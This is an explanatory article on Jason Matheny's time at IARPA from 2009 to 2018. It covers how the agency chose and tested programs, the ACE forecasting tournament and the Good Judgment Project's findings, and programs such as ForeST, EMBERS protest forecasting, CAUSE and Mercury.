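# Jason Matheny at IARPA, 2009–2018: forecasting tournaments, AI research and views on emerging technology

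## Who is Jason Matheny, and how did IARPA choose and test research?

Jason Matheny is an American economist who worked from 2009 to 2018 at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US agency that pays outside researchers to work on problems that intelligence agencies face. IARPA opened in 2007 as part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the CIA and the other US intelligence agencies. Matheny managed forecasting programs at IARPA, then directed the agency for three years, and later became president of the RAND Corporation, a think tank. His best-known program is Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a tournament in which more than 20,000 people forecast world events and IARPA scored their accuracy.

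### From global health to IARPA

Matheny planned to become an architect. Shortly after college, he came across a 1993 World Bank report that compared health programs by their cost per year of healthy life saved. Some could save a life for less than about $1,000, and the best were far more cost-effective than the worst. He went into global health instead and spent several years working on malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, mostly in South Asia. Matheny (2017) told this story in a talk to effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good.

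Matheny's work changed direction again after scientists built a poliovirus from its chemical parts in 2002. He was not very worried about polio, which had a vaccine, but he and his colleagues feared that somebody might use the same technique to remake smallpox or the 1918 influenza, or to make something worse. He began working on defenses against engineered pathogens, which led him to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others studied risks from emerging technologies. Matheny did not rate himself highly as a researcher on such questions. He said he joined the government because he thought he could do more by finding a way to "deliver more funding to people who were smarter than me".

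Matheny gave this account eight years after the fact, to an audience he was trying to recruit. But he gave much the same reason to readers in the intelligence business. In *Quantum Leaps*, a 2016 Trajectory Magazine article, he spoke of multiplying his own research effort by 100. He also expressed his concern about catastrophe to audiences that were not already sympathetic. When Lloren (2017), in *How IARPA's Technologies Are Protecting the National Security of the United States*, asked for his favorite piece of advice, he named Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximize the chance of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids an existential catastrophe.

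Matheny had a separate reason for supporting forecasting research. He had read *Expert Political Judgment*, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock measured how well people predict world events and found that many did little better than chance. In a 2023 interview, Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*, Matheny said that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions of dollars, so even a one-point gain in the accuracy of such judgments would be worth tens of billions. He said hardly anyone was funding research on how to achieve that gain.

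Matheny joined IARPA in 2009 as a program manager in its Office of Incisive Analysis. ODNI (2015) credited him with conceiving and managing ACE and Open Source Indicators, a program to forecast events such as unrest and disease outbreaks. He then became associate office director and, later, head of the new Office for Anticipating Surprise. The Computer History Museum's profile *Jason Matheny* gives no dates for the associate director post. He was an office director by June 30, 2015, when the agenda in Rieber's (2015) *CREATE Proposers' Day* listed him under that title.

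James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, made Matheny director of IARPA on August 3, 2015, effective immediately. Otto's *Jason Matheny named IARPA director* reported that the previous director, Peter Highnam, had left in July. On August 14, 2018, Clapper's successor, Dan Coats, chose Matheny's deputy, the engineer Stacey Dixon, to succeed him. According to Intelligence Community News' *Stacey Dixon to be next director of IARPA*, Matheny was leaving at the end of his designated term. The Cipher Brief's *Seeking the Security Flaws in Booming Technologies* dates Dixon's start to September 2018, so Matheny's directorship ended that month or just before.

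### How an IARPA program works

IARPA has no laboratory and does no research of its own. Matheny told Eaves (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that visitors hope to see a quantum computer in the basement but find "a whole lot of white boards and drawers full of research contracts".

Lisa Porter, IARPA's first director, copied this arrangement from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), where she had managed programs. DARPA serves the armed forces, while IARPA serves the intelligence agencies, and DARPA has about 100 program managers to IARPA's 25. Bonvillian, in *IARPA*, lists the tournaments and the heavy spending on tests among IARPA's departures from the DARPA model, though Matheny told Eaves that both agencies run tournaments.

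A program starts from something the intelligence agencies want and cannot yet do. Two government planning documents list such gaps, and as director Matheny also went round the agencies asking for their top five technology problems. A scientist or engineer who would like to be a program manager then pitches a program to close one of the gaps. The pitch has to answer the Heilmeier questions, which the engineer George Heilmeier drew up when he directed DARPA. In substance, the version in IARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* runs:

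1. What is the program trying to do?
2. Who does this today, how, and where do their methods fall short?
3. What is new in the proposed approach, and why could it succeed now?
4. What difference would success make?
5. How much time and money will it need, and what are its midterm and final exams?

The exams in the fifth question matter most for what comes later, because they require the candidate to say at the outset how anyone would know that the program had failed. The questions are harder than they look. David Moehring, who went on to run quantum-computing programs at IARPA, recalled that after his first attempt Porter thought he was clearly competent technically but needed practice at managing programs with milestones. He reworked his answers and got the job.

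Matheny described the pitch to Statecraft as a cross between a dissertation defense and an appeal to a venture capitalist. He guessed that an acceptable idea has a chance of success somewhere between 5% and 50%. He also had doubts about this taste for risk. An easy problem that everyone has neglected may be the best buy of all, yet agencies of this kind tend to pass it over. And the Heilmeier list has no question about whether somebody else would do the work anyway. (As director he did add questions, mostly about theft and misuse.)

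Before a program begins, IARPA weighs the benefits and drawbacks of keeping it secret. Most academics can't work on secret programs because they lack security clearances. The agency leaves most of its research unclassified. The program manager then holds a "proposers' day", where researchers can comment on the idea, and publishes a call for proposals.

Matheny said that putting experts in a room is one of the worst ways to decide which proposals to fund, because the loudest or most senior person tends to win. He was speaking at a 2017 event covered by Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017). He preferred judges who don't know whose proposal they are reading, or a simple average of scores. IARPA seems to have only partly adopted this approach. Matheny said it was using more crowdsourcing to rate proposals, but Bonvillian describes program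 managers leading the reviews themselves, and Matheny later described the manager or a small panel making the choice at the ARPA agencies.

In an IARPA research tournament, several teams win contracts to work on the same problem, and IARPA scores them all on the same measures. The teams come from universities, companies and government laboratories. About a third of the money goes to universities and another third to small firms. The program manager does not tell the teams how to solve the problem, so a team with an unfashionable method can stay in as long as its scores are good enough.

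Most programs of this type hire a separate group to test the teams' work, usually from a research center with long-term government funding. Matheny argued that such a center's funding is secure enough for it to deliver bad news. Trajectory Magazine reported that testing takes about a quarter of a program's budget, or some $2.5 million a year for a typical unclassified program, which implies a total budget of around $10 million a year. In the 2017 talk, Matheny gave the example of John Julias, a biologist with more than $50 million to spend on ways of screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, a quarter of it on testing. He also said there that a fourth of the agency's whole budget went to test and evaluation. Outsiders can't check that figure because IARPA's total budget is classified.

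Program managers call each team every two weeks, read a report each month and meet the team every quarter. Every six months, IARPA's senior staff, outside reviewers and the agencies that might use the results decide whether each team, and the program as a whole, should continue. Usually at least one team drops out in each phase. Highnam used to warn managers against funding their "pet rocks". The term limit also helps prevent this, because managers can stay five years at most and many programs end under someone who did not start them.

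Matheny estimated that about 20% of programs and as many as half of the separate research efforts stop without reaching a solution. About 70% of programs led to a transfer of technology to an intelligence agency, but he told the 2017 audience that the figure should be 50%, because a higher one meant that IARPA was choosing problems that were too easy. According to Bonvillian, the 70% covers programs past their midpoint that have handed over at least one piece of technology. A program could therefore be counted even if it missed its main goal or the agency hardly used the technology.

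### Scoring forecasts before the answer is known

Many technologies are easy to test fairly. Testers can compare speech-recognition systems by playing each one the same new recordings and counting its mistakes. Forecasting is harder to test fairly because forecasters already know the outcomes of the past events that would be convenient to use.

Matheny met this problem often. He told Eaves that "a lot of people" would claim their system could have forecast some event had it been running at the time, and that they had slides showing the model predicting past events. Dixon, his successor, similarly complained that organizations marketed products by claiming they would have predicted the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010.

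Such a demonstration proves very little, because someone who knows that a revolt broke out can try indicators until some combination predicts it in the right month. The slide need not show how often the same combination would have wrongly predicted revolts in countries that had none. Careful modelers hold back part of the historical record and test on that, which helps, but they still choose their variables knowing roughly what mattered. IARPA instead asked for forecasts of real events before they happened and scored the results. Under the plan for ACE in IARPA's *ACE Proposers Day Brief*, the program manager would issue a steady supply of questions after the first year, while the teams submitted forecasts and IARPA scored them as events unfolded.

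The rule also meant that IARPA didn't have to decide in advance which method was best, because human judgment, machine learning and mixtures of the two could all answer the same questions. Testing this way is slow, since a twelve-month forecast can take a year to score. It also requires many questions, because one event is little evidence of how accurate a forecaster's probabilities are.

### The Brier score

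If a forecaster gives an election upset a 75% chance and it does not happen, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, because events with a 75% chance fail to happen one time in four. The usual way to grade probability forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It measures error, so lower scores are better.

In its two-sided form the score counts both possible answers, "yes" and "no". For each, take the probability that the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if that answer proved right or 0 if it proved wrong, and square the result. Then add the two squares. A forecast of 75% for "yes" is also a forecast of 25% for "no", so:

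- if the event happens, the score is (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125;
- if it does not, the score is (0.75 − 0)² + (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125.

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a fully confident mistake scores 2. Some researchers count only one of the two squared errors, which halves every score, so scores from different studies are comparable only when they are on the same scale.

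The squaring punishes overconfidence. Take four events of which three happen, and four forecasters who each give the same probability every time:

| Probability given each time | Score when the event happens | Score when it does not | Average over the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| 95% | 0.005 | 1.805 | 0.455 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

The forecaster who was certain every time, and right three times out of four, scores no better than the one who always said 50%. The forecaster whose stated probability matched how often the events occurred has the best average score. In general, if an event's true probability is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is 2(f − p)² + 2p(1 − p). The first term is zero only when f equals p, so a forecaster who wants a good score has no reason to raise or lower an honest estimate. The second term depends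 only on the event and is largest when p is near 50%. A low score may therefore reflect easy questions, and a comparison between forecasters is fair only if they answered the same ones.

### Prediction polls and prediction markets

There are two common ways to combine many people's opinions into one forecast. In a prediction poll, people state their probabilities directly and can revise them as news arrives, and a formula, most simply an average, combines the answers. In the Statecraft interview, Matheny explains why averaging works by treating each judgment as the truth plus random error plus systematic bias. The random errors tend to cancel out, but the biases cancel only if people rely on different information and ways of thinking, so averaging helps less when everyone reads the same newspaper.

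In a prediction market, people trade contracts instead. A contract might pay $1 if a government falls by June and nothing otherwise. If it sells for 60 cents, the market's forecast is roughly 60%. A trader who believes the true chance is 75% expects to gain 15 cents on each contract and will buy, which pushes the price up. Research markets often use play money, but the incentive works the same way.

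IARPA argued for markets in a summary of a science-forecasting program that Matheny managed. It said that pooling opinions cancels out individual bias but also dilutes the views of the best-informed people, while a market gives more influence to users who have been accurate. This is a fair objection to a plain average, but a weaker one to a poll that gives extra weight to people with good records. Finding out which method does better requires running both on the same questions, as ACE did.

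## What did the ACE tournament and Tetlock's Good Judgment Project find?

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, which drew on some 20 years of predictions, got Matheny interested in how to improve human forecasting. ACE was his attempt to find out, and he was its first manager. Steven Rieber, also of IARPA, seems to have taken over later, since a US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, lists him as its contact.

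IARPA ran ACE from June 2010 to June 2015. Matheny told Harbert in *IARPA's New Director Wants You to Surprise Him* that ACE's forecasters made over two million judgments. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* lists five prime contractors: Applied Research Associates, Draper Laboratory, George Mason University, Jacobs Strategic Solutions Group and the University of California, Berkeley. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project from the University of Pennsylvania, with colleagues at Berkeley and elsewhere.

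Each team recruited its own volunteers, put about 100 questions a year to them and chose its own way of combining their answers into a single forecast. One question from September 2011 was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. An independent evaluator compared the accuracy of the teams' daily forecasts with that of the plain average of a separate group's forecasts. IARPA's target was for teams to beat that average by more than 50%.

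The Good Judgment Project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to figures quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. It also beat its university rivals by 30% to 70%. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that IARPA then stopped funding the other four teams.

Some of this lead may have come from recruitment. Volunteers had to give about an hour a week, and four of the five teams had trouble finding and keeping enough of them, while the Good Judgment Project lost only 7% of its forecasters in the first year and 3% in the second. A contest between whole teams can't show whether the winner had better forecasters or better methods. The project's own experiments were more informative because it randomly assigned people to different ways of working.

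### Training, teams and superforecasters

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reported on the first two years, which covered 199 questions. The volunteers were not representative of the public, since all had at least a bachelor's degree, nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate training, and 83% were men. Those who answered enough questions received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of their accuracy.

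Some volunteers took a 45-minute course in probability. It taught them to start from a reference class (how often similar events have happened before), to average whatever polls, models and expert opinions they could find, and to watch for overconfidence. Others took a course on imagining scenarios, and the rest took no course. The project also varied how much contact volunteers had with each other. Some forecast alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some joined online teams of up to 25.

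The probability course helped more than the scenario course, which helped more than nothing. Seeing other people's numbers improved accuracy, and working in a team improved it further. In the second year the project kept only the probability course and the solo and team conditions, and gave its best forecasters teams of their own. The average Brier scores for that year were:

| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
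|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Compared with untrained individuals, trained individuals had about 8% less error in the middle two weeks, untrained teams had 18% less, and trained teams had 28% less. These raw averages are only a rough guide because volunteers chose which questions to answer, but training and teamwork still helped when Mellers and colleagues compared scores within each question. Training helped less consistently than teamwork. In the first week of a question, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones.

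The project's successful teams worked quite differently from the groups Matheny criticized. He had a low opinion of expert panels and of group deliberation in general, and complained to Statecraft that most institutions still rely on the BOGSAT, a bunch of guys sitting around a table. Team members shared articles and reasons online, had guidance on how to criticize each other constructively, and then each gave a separate forecast without having to agree with a boss or with each other.

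After the first year, the project picked the five best forecasters from each of its twelve conditions, called these 60 people superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12. Their scores did not slip back toward the average in the second year, as they should have if the forecasters had merely been lucky. In the middle two weeks of a question, their error was about half that of untrained individuals and a third below that of trained teams. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) found that superforecasters sustained their performance for two years in a row.

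This is good evidence that forecasting involves skill, but weaker evidence about where the skill comes from, because the project did not assign people to elite teams at random. Better teammates may have offset some regression to the mean. Superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 on ordinary teams. Mellers et al. concluded that superforecasters were partly discovered and partly created.

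*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), by members of the same team, studied 743 participants and found that the better forecasters scored higher on cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reported that the strongest behavioral predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts. Failing to update was common. Forecasts of 100% made early in the forecasting period were right only about 70% of the time.

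Even good forecasters can do badly on a single question. One question was whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill anyone in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the historical rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the months passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

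### Why averaging works, and when it fails

IARPA scored each team's combined forecast, so the project also needed a good way to combine its volunteers' answers. Averaging can cancel the random error in Matheny's formula, but not a bias that everyone shares. Suppose the true chance of an event is 60%, and three people all lean 10 points too high and have random errors of +15, −10 and −5 points. They will say 85%, 60% and 65%. The average is 70%, which is still 10 points too high.

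Matheny hoped that a diverse crowd would cancel out much of the bias too. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues tested this on four years of the project's forecasts in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2022). They used a statistical model that splits error into noise, bias and missing information, and found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Matheny was right about random error but seems to have been optimistic about bias, at least for this crowd.

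Averaging can also waste information. Suppose three people each think an event is 70% likely, for three unrelated reasons. Someone who knew all three reasons would be more confident than any of the three people, but the average is still 70%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* makes this argument and adds a second one. Probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors near either end mostly push the average toward 50%. Both problems leave the average too close to 50%. Extremizing corrects this by moving the average closer to 0% or 100%.

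The project did this using odds. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Take forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80%:

1. The odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 4, so the log-odds are 0.405, 0.847 and 1.386.
2. The average of the log-odds is 0.880. This corresponds to odds of 2.41, or a probability of about 71%.
3. Doubling the average gives 1.759, which corresponds to odds of 5.81, or about 85%.

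The factor of two is only an illustration. On the two-sided Brier scale, where lower is better, the push has these effects:

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 71% (average) | 0.172 | 0.999 |
| 85% (extremized) | 0.043 | 1.456 |
| Change | −0.129 | +0.457 |

The loss if the event doesn't happen is about three and a half times the gain if it does. The push therefore helps on average only if events like this one happen more than 78% of the time, which is the midpoint between the two forecasts.

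So the extremizing factor has to come from data. The project estimated it from results, gave more weight to people with good records and discounted old forecasts. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2019 that the project's formula beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, found that a one-parameter version did better than several common alternatives on 69 events. A skeptical post, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, objects that the factor gives the modeler an extra free choice. That is a real concern for anyone who uses one crowd's factor on another, because people who already share what they know should need less extremizing than strangers do.

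The formula also determined whether prediction polls beat prediction markets. Satopää and colleagues found that markets reduce bias and draw out information as well as removing noise, which is more than a simple average does. But the government case study reports that polls did better than markets once the project had its advanced algorithms.

### Did superforecasters beat analysts with secret information?

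The best-known claim about ACE is that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified material. The claim comes from a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius on November 1, 2013. Citing a participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters did about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read "intercepts and other secret data", but he did not give the underlying figures.

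People usually support the claim with an unpublished 2015 study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and colleagues. It compared the project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where analysts traded on a classified network. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that continues the project's work, write that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market on 139 questions that ran from the fall of 2013 to the early summer of 2014. Fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so he can't have relied on the finished comparison. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler suggest that he may have seen results from the year before.

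*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the consultancy Arb Research, examines the study. Its most important objection is that the two sides combined their forecasts differently. The project's winning method was a weighted and extremized poll, while the analysts had only a market. When the project's volunteers also traded in a market, they did about as well as the analysts. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Much of the 34.7% difference therefore probably came from the weighting and extremizing, and nobody knows how the analysts would have done if their forecasts had been combined the same way.

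The winning method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, so its result also does not isolate the superforecasters' performance. The Arb reviewers got this wrong at first and corrected their post after a reader objected. A 2017 article by Mellers, Tetlock and others had made the same mistake, describing the result as a win for superforecasters.

A further, more technical objection is that Goldstein and colleagues compared about twenty of the project's methods and picked the best one afterwards, which favors whichever method got lucky. They replied that several other methods came within 2% of the best one, which largely answers the objection.

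The scoring rule is harder to defend because it let forecasters gain by overstating the chance that an event would happen. It averaged a forecaster's Brier scores over the days a question stayed open. If a question asked whether something would happen within 100 days and it happened on day 10, the first day's forecast made up a tenth of the final score, but if it never happened, that forecast made up only a hundredth. The project's poll forecasters worked under this rule and the analysts' market did not, so the comparison between them may not have been quite fair. The size of the effect is unknown.

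Good Judgment has conceded that its website used imprecise language, but it has also argued indirectly for the original claim. The following year, the project ran a market for superforecasters only, which was not significantly more or less accurate than the method that had beaten the analysts. This is suggestive, but the argument combines results from two different years, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two methods were equally good.

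The 30% claim, as people usually repeat it, has no direct support. Still, volunteers without clearances surprisingly matched analysts who had them when both groups traded in markets. This does not show that classified information is useless, because IARPA could ask the public only unclassified questions. Many analysts may also have been trading outside their specialties, as Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on forecasting, pointed out in reply to technicalities and colleagues.

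Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the classified market with the analysts' normal work by posting 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports as questions on the market. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities the words implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to what happened than those estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1.

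The size of that advantage is doubtful. *Too soon to tell* (2019), a published reply, objected that market traders were a small, self-selected group who may have been better at forecasting. The result also depended partly on who read the reports, because readers whose own forecasts were more accurate made the reports look more accurate.

### Why the agencies did not keep using it

IARPA and another part of ODNI launched the Intelligence Community Prediction Market in 2010. Analysts traded points instead of money, to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts on it. Yet one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market. The project's training course circulated among analysts, but none of the 25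 officials interviewed for the paper knew of any attempt to put forecasts from prediction polls into finished reports.

The market also had no agency to run it permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence agencies' joint assessments, took it over and then returned it to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a working system was outside the agency's research mission, and funding ran out in 2020.

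Matheny blames managers. "Having your homework graded is uncomfortable," he told Statecraft, and almost everybody would rather grade their own. He also cited the economist Robin Hanson's more cynical theory that leaders care less about accuracy than about protecting their status, which a crowd of junior analysts can threaten. He said the keenest users were analysts with a hard question who wanted to see what colleagues thought and why. They could watch the probability of a conflict in Kashmir change over a month, then ask what evidence had changed it. He said such a tool fades away without a protected budget and support from senior leaders.

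The interviews partly support his view. Bureaucratic politics was the most common explanation, mentioned by 60% of the officials. One thought that mid-level managers would fear a record of where they had been wrong. But 56% mentioned a separate problem, a lack of interest among decision-makers. One official said that most major foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another thought the tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Better accuracy scores would not resolve that complaint unless the forecasts also addressed questions on which a decision depends. The sample was small, and Samotin and colleagues found many of the officials through earlier forecasting projects, so it may understate how many analysts thought the market was a waste of time.

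Britain's intelligence agencies built a forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar, which Matheny said the IARPA work had prompted. In 2023 he knew of no comparable effort in the United States. He wanted the National Security Council, where he had worked after leaving IARPA, to put its main questions on a forecasting platform, including questions about what would probably happen if the president took a particular action. He said that officials there were short of sleep and had little time to read, and that a formal intelligence estimate could take months.

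## Which other forecasting and AI programs did IARPA run under Matheny?

IARPA modeled several later tournaments on ACE. Matheny managed some of the agency's other forecasting programs himself, and after August 2015 he oversaw the rest as director, along with a good deal of machine-learning research.

| Program | Aim | Dates | Matheny's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Indicators (OSI) | Forecast unrest, elections and disease from public data | April 2012–April 2015 | Managed it |
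| ForeST | Forecast progress in science and technology | June 2013–June 2015 | Managed it |
| Mercury | Forecast crises from intercepted communications | Announced February 2015 | Inherited it as director |
| CREATE | Improve analysts' reasoning | Proposers' day June 2015 | Inherited the plan as director |
| CAUSE | Forecast cyberattacks | By late 2015 | Oversaw it as director |
| Finder | Work out where a photograph was taken | By late 2015 | Oversaw it as director |
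| Hybrid Forecasting Competition | Combine human and machine forecasts | August 2017–May 2020 | Saw it begin as director |
| Babel and MATERIAL | Recognize and translate neglected languages | By early 2018 | Oversaw them as director |
| MICrONS | Learn from the brain's circuits | By early 2018 | Oversaw it as director |
| HECTOR | Compute on encrypted data | By early 2018 | Oversaw it as director |

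A date with "by" marks when Matheny discussed the program in public, so the work may have begun earlier. ODNI also credits him with managing Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition, a program to find emerging technologies in technical writing.

### Forecasting technology

ForeST applied ACE's approach to science and engineering. Matheny told Harbert that about 15,000 people forecast around 1,000 milestones over two years, such as which supercomputer would be the world's fastest at the end of 2013. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* gives other examples, including the price of Google Glass at its public release and the date of the first working graphene-based nano-antenna. Participants traded in a prediction market called SciCast, which also took conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another happens.

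Matheny said the crowd clearly beat both statistical forecasts of technology trends and small groups of experts. IARPA reported that independent testers found the market up to 40% more accurate than existing benchmarks. The 40% figure was the best result, and IARPA did not give the average.

### Forecasting protests from public data

OSI rested on the idea that people change how they communicate, shop and travel before many large events, and that these changes leave traces in public data. IARPA's *Open Source Indicators (OSI)* lists social media, web searches, Wikipedia edits, satellite images and online reservations among the sources. HRL Laboratories, Raytheon BBN and Virginia Tech led the three teams.

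Virginia Tech's system, EMBERS, began forecasting protests in ten Latin American countries in November 2012. Each warning gave a date, a city, the group that would protest, the reason and a probability. EMBERS emailed about 40 warnings a day to IARPA with no human involved. Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues (2014), in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*, describe the five models behind them:

- The planned-protest model searched news, tweets and Facebook for phrases such as "plan to strike" near a future date.
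- A regression model used daily counts of protest-related words, exchange rates and the number of people using Tor, which hides their identity online.
- A third model started with a few words such as "protest" and kept adding terms that appeared with them on Twitter. This is how EMBERS picked up Venezuelan protests over a shortage of toilet paper.
- The cascades model tracked how a topic spread from Twitter users to their followers.
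- The baseline model assumed that the recent pattern of protests would continue.

A final stage removed duplicates and held back warnings that looked weak.

MITRE, the independent tester, compared the warnings with protests its analysts found in newspapers. A warning could earn up to one point each for the date, the place, the type of protest and the group. It lost a seventh of a point for each day the date was off, and earned a third of a point each for the right country, state and city. Suppose a warning was two days off, named the right country and state but the wrong city, and had the right type of protest but the wrong group. It would score 5/7 + 2/3 + 1 + 0, or about 2.4 out of 4.

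Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, give these results for the end of the third year:

| Measure | IARPA's target | EMBERS |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead time | 7 days | 9.76 days |
| Average quality, out of 4 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Share of warnings that matched a protest | 80% | 87% |
| Share of protests that matched a warning | 80% | 79% |
| Probability score (1 is perfect) | 0.85 | 0.88 |

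These are good results, but the scoring rules were lenient. Lead time was measured to the day a newspaper reported the protest, so a warning could count even if the protest had already happened. The rules also paired warnings with protests in whatever way gave the highest total score, as long as they were in the same country and within a week of each other. With hundreds of protests a month, some warnings were bound to match by chance.

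A comparison with a simple forecast based on the previous three months is a better test. EMBERS scored about 0.4 quality points higher under the lenient rules and 1.0 higher when a match also had to be within 300 kilometers. Its advantage came in months of major unrest, and in ordinary months the simple forecast did about as well.

Matheny told Harbert that OSI accurately forecast the Brazilian Spring, the mass protests of June 2013 that began over bus fares. This is only partly right, because Muthiah and colleagues report that EMBERS missed the start of the protests, then correctly forecast their growth and spread. About 68% of its warnings in that period came from the planned-protest model. *Early Warning for Epidemic Outbreaks*, by the GDELT Project, a rival monitoring project, argues that collecting announcements of protests is "merely filtering", not forecasting. That seems fair for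 the planned-protest warnings, although an analyst who can't read every local notice in Portuguese may still find them very useful.

Some of the failures had mundane causes. EMBERS forecast nationwide protests in Mexico on December 1, 2014, but failed to predict the cities or the scale, probably in part because protesters wrote the date as "#1Dmx". In early 2015 the team switched to new date-reading software and adapted it to Portuguese by translating its Spanish rules. The adaptation worked badly, and EMBERS underestimated the protests in Brazil that March.

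### Was an IARPA team first to report Ebola?

Matheny also told Harbert that an OSI team was the first to notify US public health officials of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. He probably meant HealthMap, a disease-monitoring project at Harvard, since Lloren reports that he credited IARPA-funded teams there.

According to the GDELT Project, a Guinean health official announced on state television on March 13, 2014, that an unidentified hemorrhagic fever had broken out, and the news agency Xinhua reported it that day. Guinea's government also notified the World Health Organization (WHO). HealthMap found its first news report on March 14 and issued an alert on March 19, four days before the WHO's public statement. *Automated monitoring of tweets for early detection of the 2014 Ebola epidemic* gives the same dates for Guinea's health ministry, HealthMap's first detection and the WHO's statement.

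HealthMap's software found news coverage of an Ebola outbreak that the Guinean government already knew about, though HealthMap may well have been the first to tell American officials. Lloren links the detection to signs such as canceled dinner reservations and crowded pharmacies, but Matheny said in 2015 that the team had detected news reports. IARPA says OSI's warnings of rare diseases came an average of six days before the first news report, but this was not true of Ebola.

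### Forecasting cyberattacks and using intercepted communications

CAUSE looked for signs that hackers were preparing an attack. Matheny gave Eaves several examples. Prices for malicious software may rise on the black market when more buyers want it. Hackers often probe a network before a major attack, which can cause small faults that users report to the help desk. They may also search the web for the addresses of computers they plan to target. One CAUSE team noticed a lot of talk about Mirai, software that takes over internet-connected devices, on hacker forums before hackers used it in a large attack in the fall of 2016.

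The Mirai example is suggestive, but it involved noticing talk about a tool rather than forecasting an attack, and Matheny gave no accuracy scores. Hackers can also change their behavior once they know what forecasters are watching, whereas disease forecasters, he told Eaves, don't have to worry about "influenza reading the journal articles".

Mercury tested whether secret data could improve forecasts. It used signals intelligence, which includes intercepted communications, to forecast military action, terrorism, political crises and disease in Arabic-speaking countries of the Middle East and North Africa. IARPA said the program was needed because public data are often late, inaccurate or missing, according to Nextgov's *Using SIGINT to detect trends* (2015). Kristen Jordan managed Mercury, according to The Cipher Brief's *Predictive Analytics a New Tool for the Intelligence Community*.

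At a Harvard forum in about the winter of 2017–18, Matheny said that Mercury's teams could forecast real military mobilizations and terrorist attacks before they happened (Belfer Center, *The Public Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*). He did not say how often the forecasts were right, or how much the intercepts added beyond public data.

### Combining people and machines

IARPA announced the Hybrid Forecasting Competition in August 2017, and Seth Goldstein managed it. The main published results come from a trial that ran from April to November 2019, after Matheny had left. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) describe the trial in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*.

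Their system, SAGE, had 547 human forecasters, whom the organizers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. SAGE randomly assigned them to see historical data, the same data plus a machine forecast, or a version whose settings they could change. A separate control group of 538 people used a different platform with no charts or machine forecasts. The 398 questions were on subjects such as elections, oil prices and flu cases.

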